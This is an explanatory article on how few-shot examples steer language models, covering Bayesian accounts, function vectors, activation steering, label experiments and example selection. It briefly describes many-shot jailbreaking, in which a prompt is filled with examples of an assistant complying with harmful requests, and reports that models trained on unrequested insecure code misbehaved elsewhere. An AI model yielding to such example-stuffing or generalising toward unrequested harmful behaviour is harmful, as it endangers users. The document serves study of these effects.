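# Choosing Few-Shot Examples to Steer Language Models, and the Signals Examples Carry Without Stating Them

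## What few-shot examples are and what they can convey

A few-shot prompt gives a language model a few worked examples, followed by a new case to handle. A language model is a program that produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, called the prompt, so the examples affect how it handles the new case. Someone who wants to sort product reviews by sentiment can describe the labels, include three reviews with the correct label beside each, or do both. Few-shot prompts can also be used for translation, for filling in forms, and for conveying things that are hard to describe in an instruction, such as a tone of voice.

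Such a prompt normally has an instruction, some examples and a query. The instruction describes the task and is sometimes missing. An example is an input together with the response it received; research papers also write "demonstration", "exemplar" or "shot". The query is the new input, the one that still lacks a response. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, a survey of how example data affects models, write the whole as

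C = {I, S, x_test}, with S = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)}

where I is the instruction, each x an input, each y its response, and x_test the query. With K = 0 the prompt is zero-shot, with K = 1 one-shot, and with a handful of examples few-shot. For dozens or more the usual term is many-shot. The K examples generally come out of a larger collection, the example pool, and different picks from the same pool can lead to different answers.

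OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, the company's guide for developers, includes a complete few-shot prompt. The instruction asks for a one-word label, Positive, Negative or Neutral, and three labeled reviews follow. One praising a pair of headphones is labeled Positive, one complaining of terrible customer service is labeled Negative, and one calling the battery life okay but the ear pads cheap is labeled Neutral. The instruction doesn't say how to label a mixed review, but the last example shows that it counts as neutral.

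### Where the examples sit

A chat model receives its prompt as a series of messages. The developer's standing instructions go into a system prompt (OpenAI now calls it a "developer message"), which takes priority over what the user types. OpenAI suggests putting examples there, after the instructions and before any background documents. Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, recommends wrapping each example in a pair of tags so that Claude can distinguish examples from instructions.

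Examples can also take the form of earlier dialogue turns. The developer makes up a short conversation and puts the query at the end of it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that earlier assistant messages do not have to come from Claude, so this is a legitimate use. An example in this form looks like something the assistant has already done, because nothing labels it as an example.

Where examples appear in a prompt can change a model's answers. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved a fixed block of five examples between the start and end of the system prompt and the start and end of the user's message, for ten open models and eight tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the block from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of the answers from a 3-billion-parameter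 Llama 3 model and fewer than 10% from the 70-billion-parameter version. Early positions usually worked best, but the larger Llama did better on school arithmetic with the examples after the query. These results are a reason to test placement, but much stronger models have since appeared, and the effect may be a different size today.

### Base models, post-training and in-context learning

Language models are first pre-trained to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and web forums. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues whatever document it is given. Given a bare question, it may answer, or it may write four more questions if the text looks like the start of a quiz. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how a few-shot prompt addresses this. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues gave a base model fourteen conversations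 in which an assistant behaves helpfully, followed by the user's request. After these examples, the most probable continuation is another helpful reply, so the base model serves as a rudimentary assistant.

Post-training builds that behaviour into the model itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential three-step method from OpenAI. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write good responses and trained the model on those responses. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to earn high scores from the second. Ouyang and colleagues wanted the model to serve explicit intentions, such as following an instruction, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and harmless. A post-trained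 model therefore brings habits to any prompt, including habits about things the prompt does not mention.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the contents of its prompt, while its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same. The change lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the term standard in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They meant it to be neutral on whether a model learns something new from the examples or only recognises a pattern from its training.

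### Drawing out an ability, and moving a default

That neutral term covers two different uses of examples. A base model trained on a lot of French and English can already translate between them, and two translated sentences in the prompt make translation the likely continuation. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call this capability elicitation in *Spectrum Tuning*. The task has a right answer, and the examples get the model to use an ability it already has to reach it.

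Suppose a user wants an email written in her own style. The model can't know how she writes from general ability alone, so her old emails have to shift its prior, meaning how probable each way of writing is for the model before it sees any examples. Sorensen and colleagues use the term "in-context steerability" for the ability to let new information in the prompt override a prior. In their measurements, post-training usually preserved general ability but often weakened steerability.

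In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) drew a similar distinction, between task recognition and task learning, and tested it by changing the labels in the examples. With labels assigned at random, a model can still recognise that the task is, say, judging film reviews, and rely on what it already knows. With arbitrary symbols in place of the labels, it has to learn the mapping from the examples. Recognition worked even in models of 350 million parameters and hardly improved with size, whereas learning improved with bigger models and more examples. Sorensen and colleagues, two years later, ask whether the model would have favoured the answer anyway. For anyone trying to change an assistant's manner, that is a more useful question than where the answer comes from, which is what Pan and colleagues asked.

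One set of examples often does both jobs. The headphone reviews in OpenAI's sample prompt draw out the model's ability to judge sentiment and also steer it towards a particular way of classifying mixed reviews.

### How examples became optional

Before 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, could often perform a task from just the 10 to 100 examples that fit in its prompt. On a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. They also noted that without an example, even people can find a request unclear, such as a request for a table of 200 metres world records that doesn't specify the columns.

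Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow written requests, soon took over much of this work. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) presented FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model further trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. FLAN without examples beat GPT-3 with examples by a large margin on six datasets, all from types of task held out of that training. Ouyang and colleagues then compared their largest model with GPT-3 of the same size. Their labellers preferred the new model's outputs 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt narrowed the gap, but the labellers still preferred the new model 71% of the time.

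The trend has continued for problems with one right answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested mathematics problems using worked solutions from strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 as examples. These examples beat the traditional hand-written ones but, in all but a few configurations, brought little or no gain over a prompt with no examples. OpenAI accordingly advises developers in *Reasoning best practices* to try its o-series models without examples first.

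By contrast, Google's guide to the Gemini models, *Prompt design strategies*, recommends always including examples in prompts, and Anthropic counts them among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. This advice conflicts with OpenAI's less than it seems to, because OpenAI was writing about models that reason their way to an answer, and a model cannot deduce which format or tone a developer prefers.

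### Implicit signals

An implicit signal is information that the prompt doesn't state but that a set of examples conveys through its regularities. A single example can carry several. In Google's *Include few-shot examples*, a guide for its cloud customers, the task is to turn a phone's description into structured data. Without an example, the model returned fields with capitalised names. Google then added one example, about a wifi router, with lower-case field names, and the model switched to lower case. The model also added a field from the example that its earlier output had lacked, called "product", and put the phone's name in it. The guide explains the switch to lower case but doesn't discuss the new field.

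Examples sometimes convey a norm, or standard of acceptable behaviour in a setting, that the prompt's author intended but did not write down. In Google's Gemini guide, a model asked to choose the better of two explanations of snow picked the longer one because it gave more detail. Google then put two examples before the question, about the blue sky and earthquakes, in which the shorter explanation won, and the model picked the shorter explanation of snow as well. The prompt never mentioned length. The winner came second in one example and first in the other, which rules out "always choose the second". However, both winners were also sentence fragments without a main verb, and the examples don't show which property counted. This ambiguity doesn't affect the snow question, because both of its explanations are full sentences.

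A regularity can also arise by accident, perhaps because one person wrote all the examples in an afternoon or because every complaint in the pool happened to be about food. Schoch and Ji list features that researchers have shown models to pick up from examples: letters and symbols, common and rare words, length, style, and a topic that tends to appear with one label. Such a feature is a spurious cue when it correlates with the right answers but has nothing to do with the task. Google's guide for Gemini allows developers to drop the instruction if the examples are clear enough, but its guide for cloud customers advises always keeping it, because without clear instructions a model may pick up unintended patterns. The cloud guide's advice seems safer, because people can easily miss patterns they put into their own examples by accident.

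Examples can also hint at what is tolerated. An example is normally a response that someone considered good enough to show, so if it guesses a figure or skips a check, that is some evidence that guessing or skipping is acceptable. This differs from an unstated norm because nobody has to want the model to guess. Marks and colleagues describe a related effect in training, where examples change the model's weights instead of appearing in its prompt. Models trained to write insecure code that nobody requested went on to misbehave in unrelated conversations, but models trained on the same code did not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. What behaviour implies about its author depends on what the author was allowed to do.

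### The tenants' assistant

Suppose a housing charity sets up an assistant whose prompt contains one line of instruction, "Answer questions from tenants about renting", and four examples.

| Tenant's question | Sample answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Can my landlord come in tomorrow? | Thanks for asking. Landlords usually have to give notice before a visit, except in an emergency. Your lease should state how much. Please check with a tenants' adviser before you refuse entry. | 32 |
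| The boiler has been broken for a week. Can I stop paying rent? | I'm sorry to hear that. Report the fault in writing and keep a copy. Withholding rent can put your tenancy at risk, so please speak to a housing lawyer first. | 30 |
| How do I get my deposit back? | Good question. Ask for it in writing, with photographs of the rooms as you left them. If the landlord refuses, please see a housing lawyer. | 25 |
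| Can my rent go up in the middle of the lease? | Thank you for your question. A fixed-term lease usually fixes the rent too, unless a clause allows increases. Please have a tenants' adviser read the clause with you. | 28 |

All four answers are polite, run under 40 words, and end with advice to see a professional, although none of these features is stated in the prompt.

The charity's lawyer might insist on the referral, and everyone there might take politeness for granted, while the answers are short only because the employee who wrote them was filling narrow cells in a spreadsheet. In that case, the referral and the politeness are unstated norms and the length is an accident. Alternatively, the answers might be short on purpose because they go out as text messages, and the employee might add a referral to everything from habit. The four answers could be word for word the same in both cases,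 because the prompt doesn't include the reasons they were written that way. A model could also infer from the answers that general advice is acceptable, since none of them includes a question about where the tenant lives, although rules on notice and rent differ from place to place.

A model can still judge whether the answers are likely to be short by chance. If half of all ordinary answers to such questions ran under 40 words, four short ones in a row would turn up by chance one time in sixteen. If only a tenth did, it would happen one time in ten thousand. Researchers often describe this kind of reasoning as Bayesian inference about a latent concept, the hidden task, rule or persona that would explain the examples. But even when chance is unlikely, the model may not be able to tell why the answers are short. The spreadsheet and the text-message limit both make four short answers nearly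 certain, so the model can't distinguish between them by counting words.

The effect of examples also depends on the model's defaults. A post-trained assistant is polite without any examples, so four polite answers hardly change its behaviour, and a polite reply to the next tenant is no evidence that they had any effect. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested such defaults using 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, models from 2024 and early 2025 satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Stronger models satisfied more unstated requirements, but this behaviour was fragile. One update made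 GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

The referral may well be conditional in this sense. Every question in the table involves a possible dispute with a landlord, but the next tenant asks what "sublet" means. The same four examples could have come from a charity that wants a referral in every reply or from one that wants a referral only where there is legal risk. Anthropic compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who lacks context on the norms of the place. A new employee could ask a colleague, but the assistant can only ask the tenant, who does not know either. Stating every rule in the prompt has a drawback, since Yang and colleagues found that models followed stated requirements less well as the list grew, with accuracy falling by up to 19%. But a fifth example, in which the assistant explains a word without adding a referral, would be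 enough to settle this one doubt.

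## How examples change a model's behaviour

The four short answers in the prompt for the tenants' assistant make a fifth short answer more likely. If we treat these answers as evidence about a latent concept, we can calculate how much more likely, and predict how many examples it takes to make a behaviour the model's usual one. The calculation uses ordinary probability theory, but researchers disagree about whether anything like it happens inside a language model.

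### Examples as evidence

Take two rival concepts. Under c, every answer has to be shorter than 40 words. Under c′ there is no rule about length, and short answers turn up at their ordinary rate. Suppose that before it sees any examples, the model gives c a probability of 1%, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a set of examples x:

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

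The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the examples are under each concept. If the examples are independent, each one multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. When half of all ordinary answers are short, a short example is twice as probable under c and doubles the odds. Four of them change the odds from 1:99 to 16:99, a probability of 14%. When only a tenth of ordinary answers are short, each example multiplies the odds by ten, and four of them bring the probability to 99%. An example therefore raises the odds more if it would be unusual without the rule, which is why some methods for choosing examples rank candidates by their likelihood ratio.

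Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of each example, added up

Log odds of z correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The model's response is a mixture of what each concept would produce, weighted by that concept's probability.

Xie and colleagues gave an early proof that a predictor working from examples can behave like this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (2023) that the proof covered the limit of infinitely many examples and assumed that text comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple process that real language does not follow. Wang and colleagues dropped that assumption and showed that a finite set of examples is enough for the best possible predictions, provided the set leaves no doubt about the concept. Their method for finding such a set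 treats examples as independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification because some examples work well only in combination.

### How fast the evidence grows

If evidence simply added up, 100 examples would carry ten times as much as 10. Measurements on real models show slower growth. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built this into a formula for N examples that all fit the concept:

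log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log prior odds and γN^(1−α) is the evidence from the examples. The exponent comes from an earlier finding that the model's prediction error on the nth example falls roughly as A/n^α. Summing this error from the first example to the Nth gives about AN^(1−α)/(1−α), so γ = A/(1−α). If α were 0, every example would count equally. With α = 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

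The last term represents activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The strength of the steering is m, and a measures how strongly the model responds to it. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Under this assumption, moving a fixed distance in that direction adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains, so they treat steering as a change to the prior.

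To illustrate the formula with invented values, suppose the log prior odds are −4.6 (the 1% from before), the evidence is √N, and there is no steering.

| Examples | Evidence | Log odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 4 | 2 | −2.6 | 7% |
| 16 | 4 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 21 | 4.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 6 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 64 | 8 | 3.4 | 97% |

Going from 0 to 4, 16, 36 and 64 examples adds 2 units of evidence at each step, but the probability of the behaviour rises by 6, 28, 45 and 17 percentage points. When the behaviour is rare, multiplying its odds, even by a large factor, leaves it rare. The same multiplication changes far more of the model's responses near even odds, and there is little left to change near 100%. A developer who doubles the number of examples from 1 to 64 would measure probabilities of 3%, 4%, 7%, 15%, 35%, 74% and 97%, so the behaviour seems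 hardly to respond at first and then changes quickly. The rise is gentler when plotted against a plain count of examples, because in this case each new example adds less evidence than the one before.

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log odds cross zero, which happens at

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the invented case, the crossing comes at 4.6², or about 21 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers it to about 7, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to about 44. A model that looks safe in safety tests with four examples of a forbidden behaviour may therefore be unsafe with 40. Attackers exploit this in many-shot jailbreaking, filling a prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

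### How well the formula fits, and what that proves

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on behaviours that models rarely show by default. Most of their data consisted of yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The examples in the prompt gave the answers that one of five personas would give, including a psychopath, a narcissist and a person who believes that life has no meaning. In each set, the persona's answer was yes for half of the statements and no for the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona by repeating one word. Another task used sentences from financial news whose labels (positive, neutral and negative) the researchers had swapped.

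They gave three post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, between 0 and 128 examples and varied the steering strength. For each persona and model, they fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α, then predicted behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Across the five personas, the correlation between predicted and measured behaviour averaged 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For Llama on the relabelled sentences, it was 0.96. The formula also fit a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but that model needed only a few examples to take on a persona.

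These fits are impressive, but the test was easier than it appears from the figures. The held-out data came from the same persona and model as the fitted data and differed only in the strength of steering. The formula can't yet predict how many examples a new persona will need, because someone has to measure b, γ and α for that persona first. Each data point was also an average over 100 randomly drawn prompts, which could produce a smooth S-shaped curve even if the model switched abruptly at a different number of examples for each prompt. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a model would carry out the inference.

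Other evidence directly contradicts the idea that models are strictly Bayesian. If a Bayesian learner draws imaginary data from its own predictions and adds them to what it has observed, its next prediction should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new. This is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models violate it, and that their uncertainty doesn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. They concluded that the hypothesis is false, but *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) still treats it as an open question. Both sets of results can be right, because a formula can match a system's average behaviour even when the system breaks the rules of probability in detail. For someone writing prompts, the formula is best taken as a description of how a model responds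 to examples, with a starting point set by training and diminishing returns as examples are added.

### Function vectors

Other researchers have looked for the effect of examples in the model's activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token of the prompt (a word or part of one) through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The layers add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The residual stream at the end of a few-shot prompt must contain whatever information the model uses to choose its answer, including what the task is.

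Two groups extracted information about the demonstrated task from a model's internal activations. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how Hendel and colleagues read it directly from the residual stream in 2023 and named it a task vector. Todd and colleagues (2024) traced it to particular attention heads. They gave a model prompts with examples of one task, such as naming a country's capital, and recorded each head's output at the last token. They then summed the outputs of a small set of heads to get a function vector. When they added this vector to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt, the model performed the task there, according to the summary in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026).

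*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated how several examples combine into one such vector, mainly in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The researchers blocked the last token's access to all but one example at a time, which gave a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the function vector of the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means identical directions. Inserting this sum into prompts without examples produced most of the original vector's effect.

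The weights depended partly on how informative an example was. "Put → put" could show either the past tense or copying, but "go → went" rules out copying. In one past-tense task, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. They received 32% of the relevant heads' attention when the model had to process each example separately, and 61% when later examples could draw on earlier ones. This resembles the Bayesian account, where evidence adds up and an example that fits both concepts equally well changes nothing. It is only a resemblance, because the model adds activations rather than log odds. The tasks were also simple word-to-word mappings.

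A function vector explains only part of how examples change a model's behaviour. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidate function-vector heads support the right answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in three small models. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified another set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that represent the task and overlap little with the function-vector heads.

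### What ten examples add to one

A function vector shows that examples leave a representation of the task in the model, but not whether they create a new mechanism or activate an existing one. Wessel (2026) addressed this question in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* with a puzzle made of arbitrary words. Each example is a group of three words, such as "cat, tree, cat" or "lamp, road, lamp", and the model has to complete "fish, door". These examples follow the ABA rule, so the answer is "fish". Under the experiment's other rule, ABB, it would be "door". Since the words are arbitrary, the model can't rely on associations between them.

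Earlier research had found three groups of attention heads that act in sequence to solve such puzzles. Abstraction heads convert the words into variables like A and B, induction heads predict the next variable, and retrieval heads look up the word it stands for. Wessel tracked these heads as the number of examples grew. On the ABA rule, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 solved 17% of the puzzles after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. The model relied on largely the same heads throughout, and some contributed up to eight times as much after ten examples as after one.

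Wessel then recorded the activations of these heads during a ten-example prompt and copied them into a prompt with one example, which raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. When the prompt had no examples, copying the activations of 16 of the 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. A prompt with no examples can't indicate which rule applies, and the model completed the same unfinished group with the first word or the second depending on which rule the copied activations came from. A function vector amplified 25-fold brought accuracy without examples to 86%, but only to 13% when the retrieval heads were switched off. The vector therefore works as an input to later parts of the network and can't perform the task without them.

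This is good evidence that, for this puzzle, examples strengthen a signal in mechanisms the model had already learned in training. The puzzle has a very simple structure, and Wessel notes that the result may not apply to more complex reasoning.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion with a harder task in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They placed the names of fruits on a grid that the model never saw. The prompt contained a random walk over the grid, written as a list of fruits, and the model had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Worked examples from other grids, with the fruits arranged differently, made the answers more accurate. Adding up to 32 examples hardly changed how well the researchers could reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. But when they erased the grid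 from the activations, performance fell more for prompts with examples. The model had apparently built a usable map without any examples, and the examples helped it use that map.

### Turning examples into a steering vector

If examples act by shifting activations, a developer can compute the shift once, apply it directly, and leave the examples out of the prompt. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) did this in *In-context Vectors*, using pairs of texts such as an informal sentence and its formal version. They ran the two texts through the model separately and subtracted the activations of the first from those of the second. They then took the main direction these differences shared as the vector and added it at every layer while the model answered a new query. A multiplier sets the vector's strength, and a negative multiplier reverses its effect, so a vector for formality can also make text less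 formal.

In one demonstration, a 7-billion-parameter model had to rewrite "couldnt figure out what author tryna say". With ordinary examples in the prompt, it produced "couldn't figure out what the author try to say". With the vector, it produced "I couldn't figure out what the author was trying to imply", which is much more formal but changes the meaning by replacing "say" with "imply".

COLD-Steer, a newer method, estimates what a small amount of training on the examples would do. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, start from a single step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error. If Z(x; θ) stands for the activations that a query x produces in a model with weights θ, the change they want is

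ΔZ = Z(x; θ − (η/N) Σ ∇L_i) − Z(x; θ)

where L_i is the error on example i, ∇L_i is the direction in the weights that increases it fastest, and η is the size of the step. The more accurate version of the method estimates ΔZ by running the query twice, once with the normal weights and once with very slightly altered ones. It adds the scaled difference to the activations and never retrains the model. The cost is memory, because it has to store a direction with as many numbers as the model has weights. A lighter version skips the second run and averages the examples' effects on the activations.

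Sharma and Trivedi tested the method on questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour they wanted. With 50 pairs of good and bad answers, the more accurate version increased how often a Llama 2 chat model preferred to refuse, from 62% to 98%. Putting ten examples in the prompt had increased it to 72%, but the comparison is uneven because 50 examples did not fit in the prompt. The rate of preferring quick rewards over larger later ones fell from 76% to 60%, although the aim was to raise it.

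Steering had much less effect on open-ended writing. A judge model scored the same chat model's refusals at 4.92 out of 10 with steering and 4.88 without. Sharma and Trivedi suspect that multiple-choice examples are poorly suited to steering open-ended text. When the goal was to match the spread of opinions within a group, the lighter version of the method helped, but the more accurate version did not.

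Bigelow and colleagues found that very strong steering reduced their models' yes/no answers to chance, and that steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Within the range where steering works, their formula implies that a vector can replace a certain number of examples, but the vector may not convey everything the examples did, such as the field names in Google's wifi router example.

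### Which parts of an example matter

An example in a classification task has a text and a label, and it can improve a model's performance even when the label is chosen at random. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They gave each model 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. The models still did clearly better with randomly labelled examples than with none.

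Other changes did more harm. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere, most set-ups lost between 3 and 16 points. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. Prompts that broke the format by showing only texts or only labels lost most of the benefit of having examples. The researchers concluded that the examples mainly showed the models what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how to lay out the answer.

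*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) soon reported that the effect of correct labels varies a lot with the set-up, including model size and prompt wording. The original experiment was also limited because random labelling in a two-label task leaves about half of the examples correct. If eight examples support the usual meaning of the labels and eight support the reverse, the evidence cancels out and the model falls back on its prior. Reversing all the labels is a better test of whether a model learns from them, because every example then supports the same unusual rule.

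Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, showed models examples with reversed labels, so that every positive review, say, was labelled "negative". They scored the answers against the normal labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the larger models, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. Larger models also did better when the labels were meaningless words like "foo" and "bar", whose use they could learn only from the examples. In Google's PaLM models, instruction tuning improved performance with meaningless labels but made the models less likely to follow reversed ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same effect of size in other models, with and without instruction tuning.

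Pan and colleagues distinguished recognising a task from learning one. This distinction explains much of the disagreement, because a model needs to learn the task only when the labels are reversed or meaningless. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) has since traced the two abilities to separate sets of attention heads.

It is less clear how small a model can be and still learn reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B with up to eight reversed examples. Its accuracy on film reviews fell from 90% without examples to 47%, so it followed the reversed labels about half the time. Krishna Kumar concluded that few-shot prompts can't overturn the meaning of labels in models of this size. But in tests by Bigelow and colleagues, the same model did learn rearranged sentiment labels, though it needed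 many more examples than it did for a persona. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose. Still, accuracy near 50% after eight examples would also be consistent with a model partway up an S-shaped curve, and showing that it had reached a limit would require a longer prompt.

Other recent results vary by task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters learned reversed labels in some tasks. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model given only examples did badly when it had to swap yes and no in its answers to whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Audio models seem closer to the models Min and colleagues studied. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels on audio clips and concluded that two such models use examples mostly to learn the set of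 labels and the output format.

In practice, labels are worth getting right. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested prompts that draw their examples from a pool in which 30% of the labels had been corrupted. Wrong labels chosen at random lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. Plausible wrong labels, taken from the categories closest to the right one, lowered it by 7.0 points, and the examples then had no demonstrable advantage over a prompt without any. Checking a random tenth of the pool recovered only 0.7 points.

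In a separate test, the damage was 13.2 points greater when all the wrong labels named the same category than when they were spread over several. The Bayesian account predicts this kind of difference, because consistent errors are evidence for a specific wrong rule and scattered errors are not. An annotator who always files complaints about deposits under "repairs" therefore does more harm to an example pool than one who makes the same number of scattered mistakes.

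## General methods for choosing examples

After checking the labels in an example pool, a prompt writer still has to choose which examples to use and how to order them. There are about 994 billion ways to pick and order four examples from a pool of 1,000, and some of the resulting prompts work much better than others. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 five random sets of examples for judging film reviews. Its accuracy was 86.9% with one set and between 93.9% and 95.8% with the other four.

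Nobody can test every prompt, so researchers use algorithms to select examples. The algorithm takes a pool of examples and a query, scores the candidates, and returns a small set. Most methods pick a new set for each query. Some scoring rules use only the texts, while others use the model's output to measure how much an example helps.

### Similarity to the query

The simplest rule is to pick the examples most like the query. KATE, the method Liu and colleagues proposed, uses an encoder, a small language model that turns a text into a vector called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. If v_q is the embedding of the query and v_i that of the ith input in the pool, the score is

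score(i) = −‖v_q − v_i‖

or, in another version, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The k examples with the highest scores go into the prompt. BM25, an older method from search engines, scores an example by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

On 100 trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly when the prompt contained the ten examples nearest to each question, and 31% with the ten farthest. On film reviews, three nearest neighbours gave 92.0% accuracy, against an average of 88.0% for random examples. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the neighbours' labels alone could predict the answer. A majority vote of those labels, without GPT-3, was right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance. The neighbours must have helped in some other way, perhaps by resembling the query in subject or phrasing.

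The encoder determines which examples count as similar. When Liu and colleagues used an encoder trained on sentiment, accuracy rose to 93.4%, while encoders trained on less closely related tasks did slightly worse than the general one. Schoch and Ji instead have a language model rewrite each input as a description of the skill it requires, then compare the descriptions, so two arithmetic problems can match even if one is about trains and the other about cakes.

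### Learning which examples help

Two texts can be similar without one being a useful example for the other. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, measured usefulness directly. For an input x with a known correct output y, they scored a candidate example e by

s(e) = p(y | e, x)

which is the probability a language model gives to the correct output when e is the only example in its prompt. A new query has no known output, so this score can't select examples for it. Rubin and colleagues instead used the score to train a retriever, EPR, on inputs whose outputs they had.

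For each training input, BM25 found 50 candidates with similar outputs. A language model scored them one by one, and the top five became positive examples and the bottom five negative ones. Training then adjusted two encoders, one for inputs and one for examples, so that an input's vector had a larger inner product with a positive example's vector than with a negative one's. For a new query, EPR only has to encode it and look up the examples with the largest inner products.

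In one test, GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, had to translate requests such as "call Zoey's wife" into formal commands for a digital assistant. It got 7.3% exactly right with random examples, 52.9% with BM25 and 64.2% with EPR. When the scoring model could see the correct command while choosing examples, accuracy was 71.6%, so EPR achieved most of the available gain. It achieved less of the gain on a second set of requests, where accuracy was 54.3% with EPR and 73.7% when the scoring model could see the correct command.

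Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models*, extended this approach to 30 tasks. Their retriever also helped on tasks it had not been trained on. They found that it worked by retrieving examples with patterns similar to the query's.

EPR scores each example as if it were alone in the prompt. If two nearly identical examples both score high, both go in, although the second adds almost nothing.

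### Diversity and coverage

Maximal marginal relevance deals with near-duplicates by choosing examples one at a time and penalising each candidate for resembling those already chosen. If S is the set chosen so far and q the query, the next pick is the candidate e with the highest

λ · sim(e, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(e, s) over all s in S

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on relevance. Suppose that the algorithm has already chosen example A, whose similarity to the query is 0.90, and that the weights are equal, so λ = 0.5.

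| Candidate | Similarity to query | Similarity to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.44 − 0.475 = −0.035 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 |

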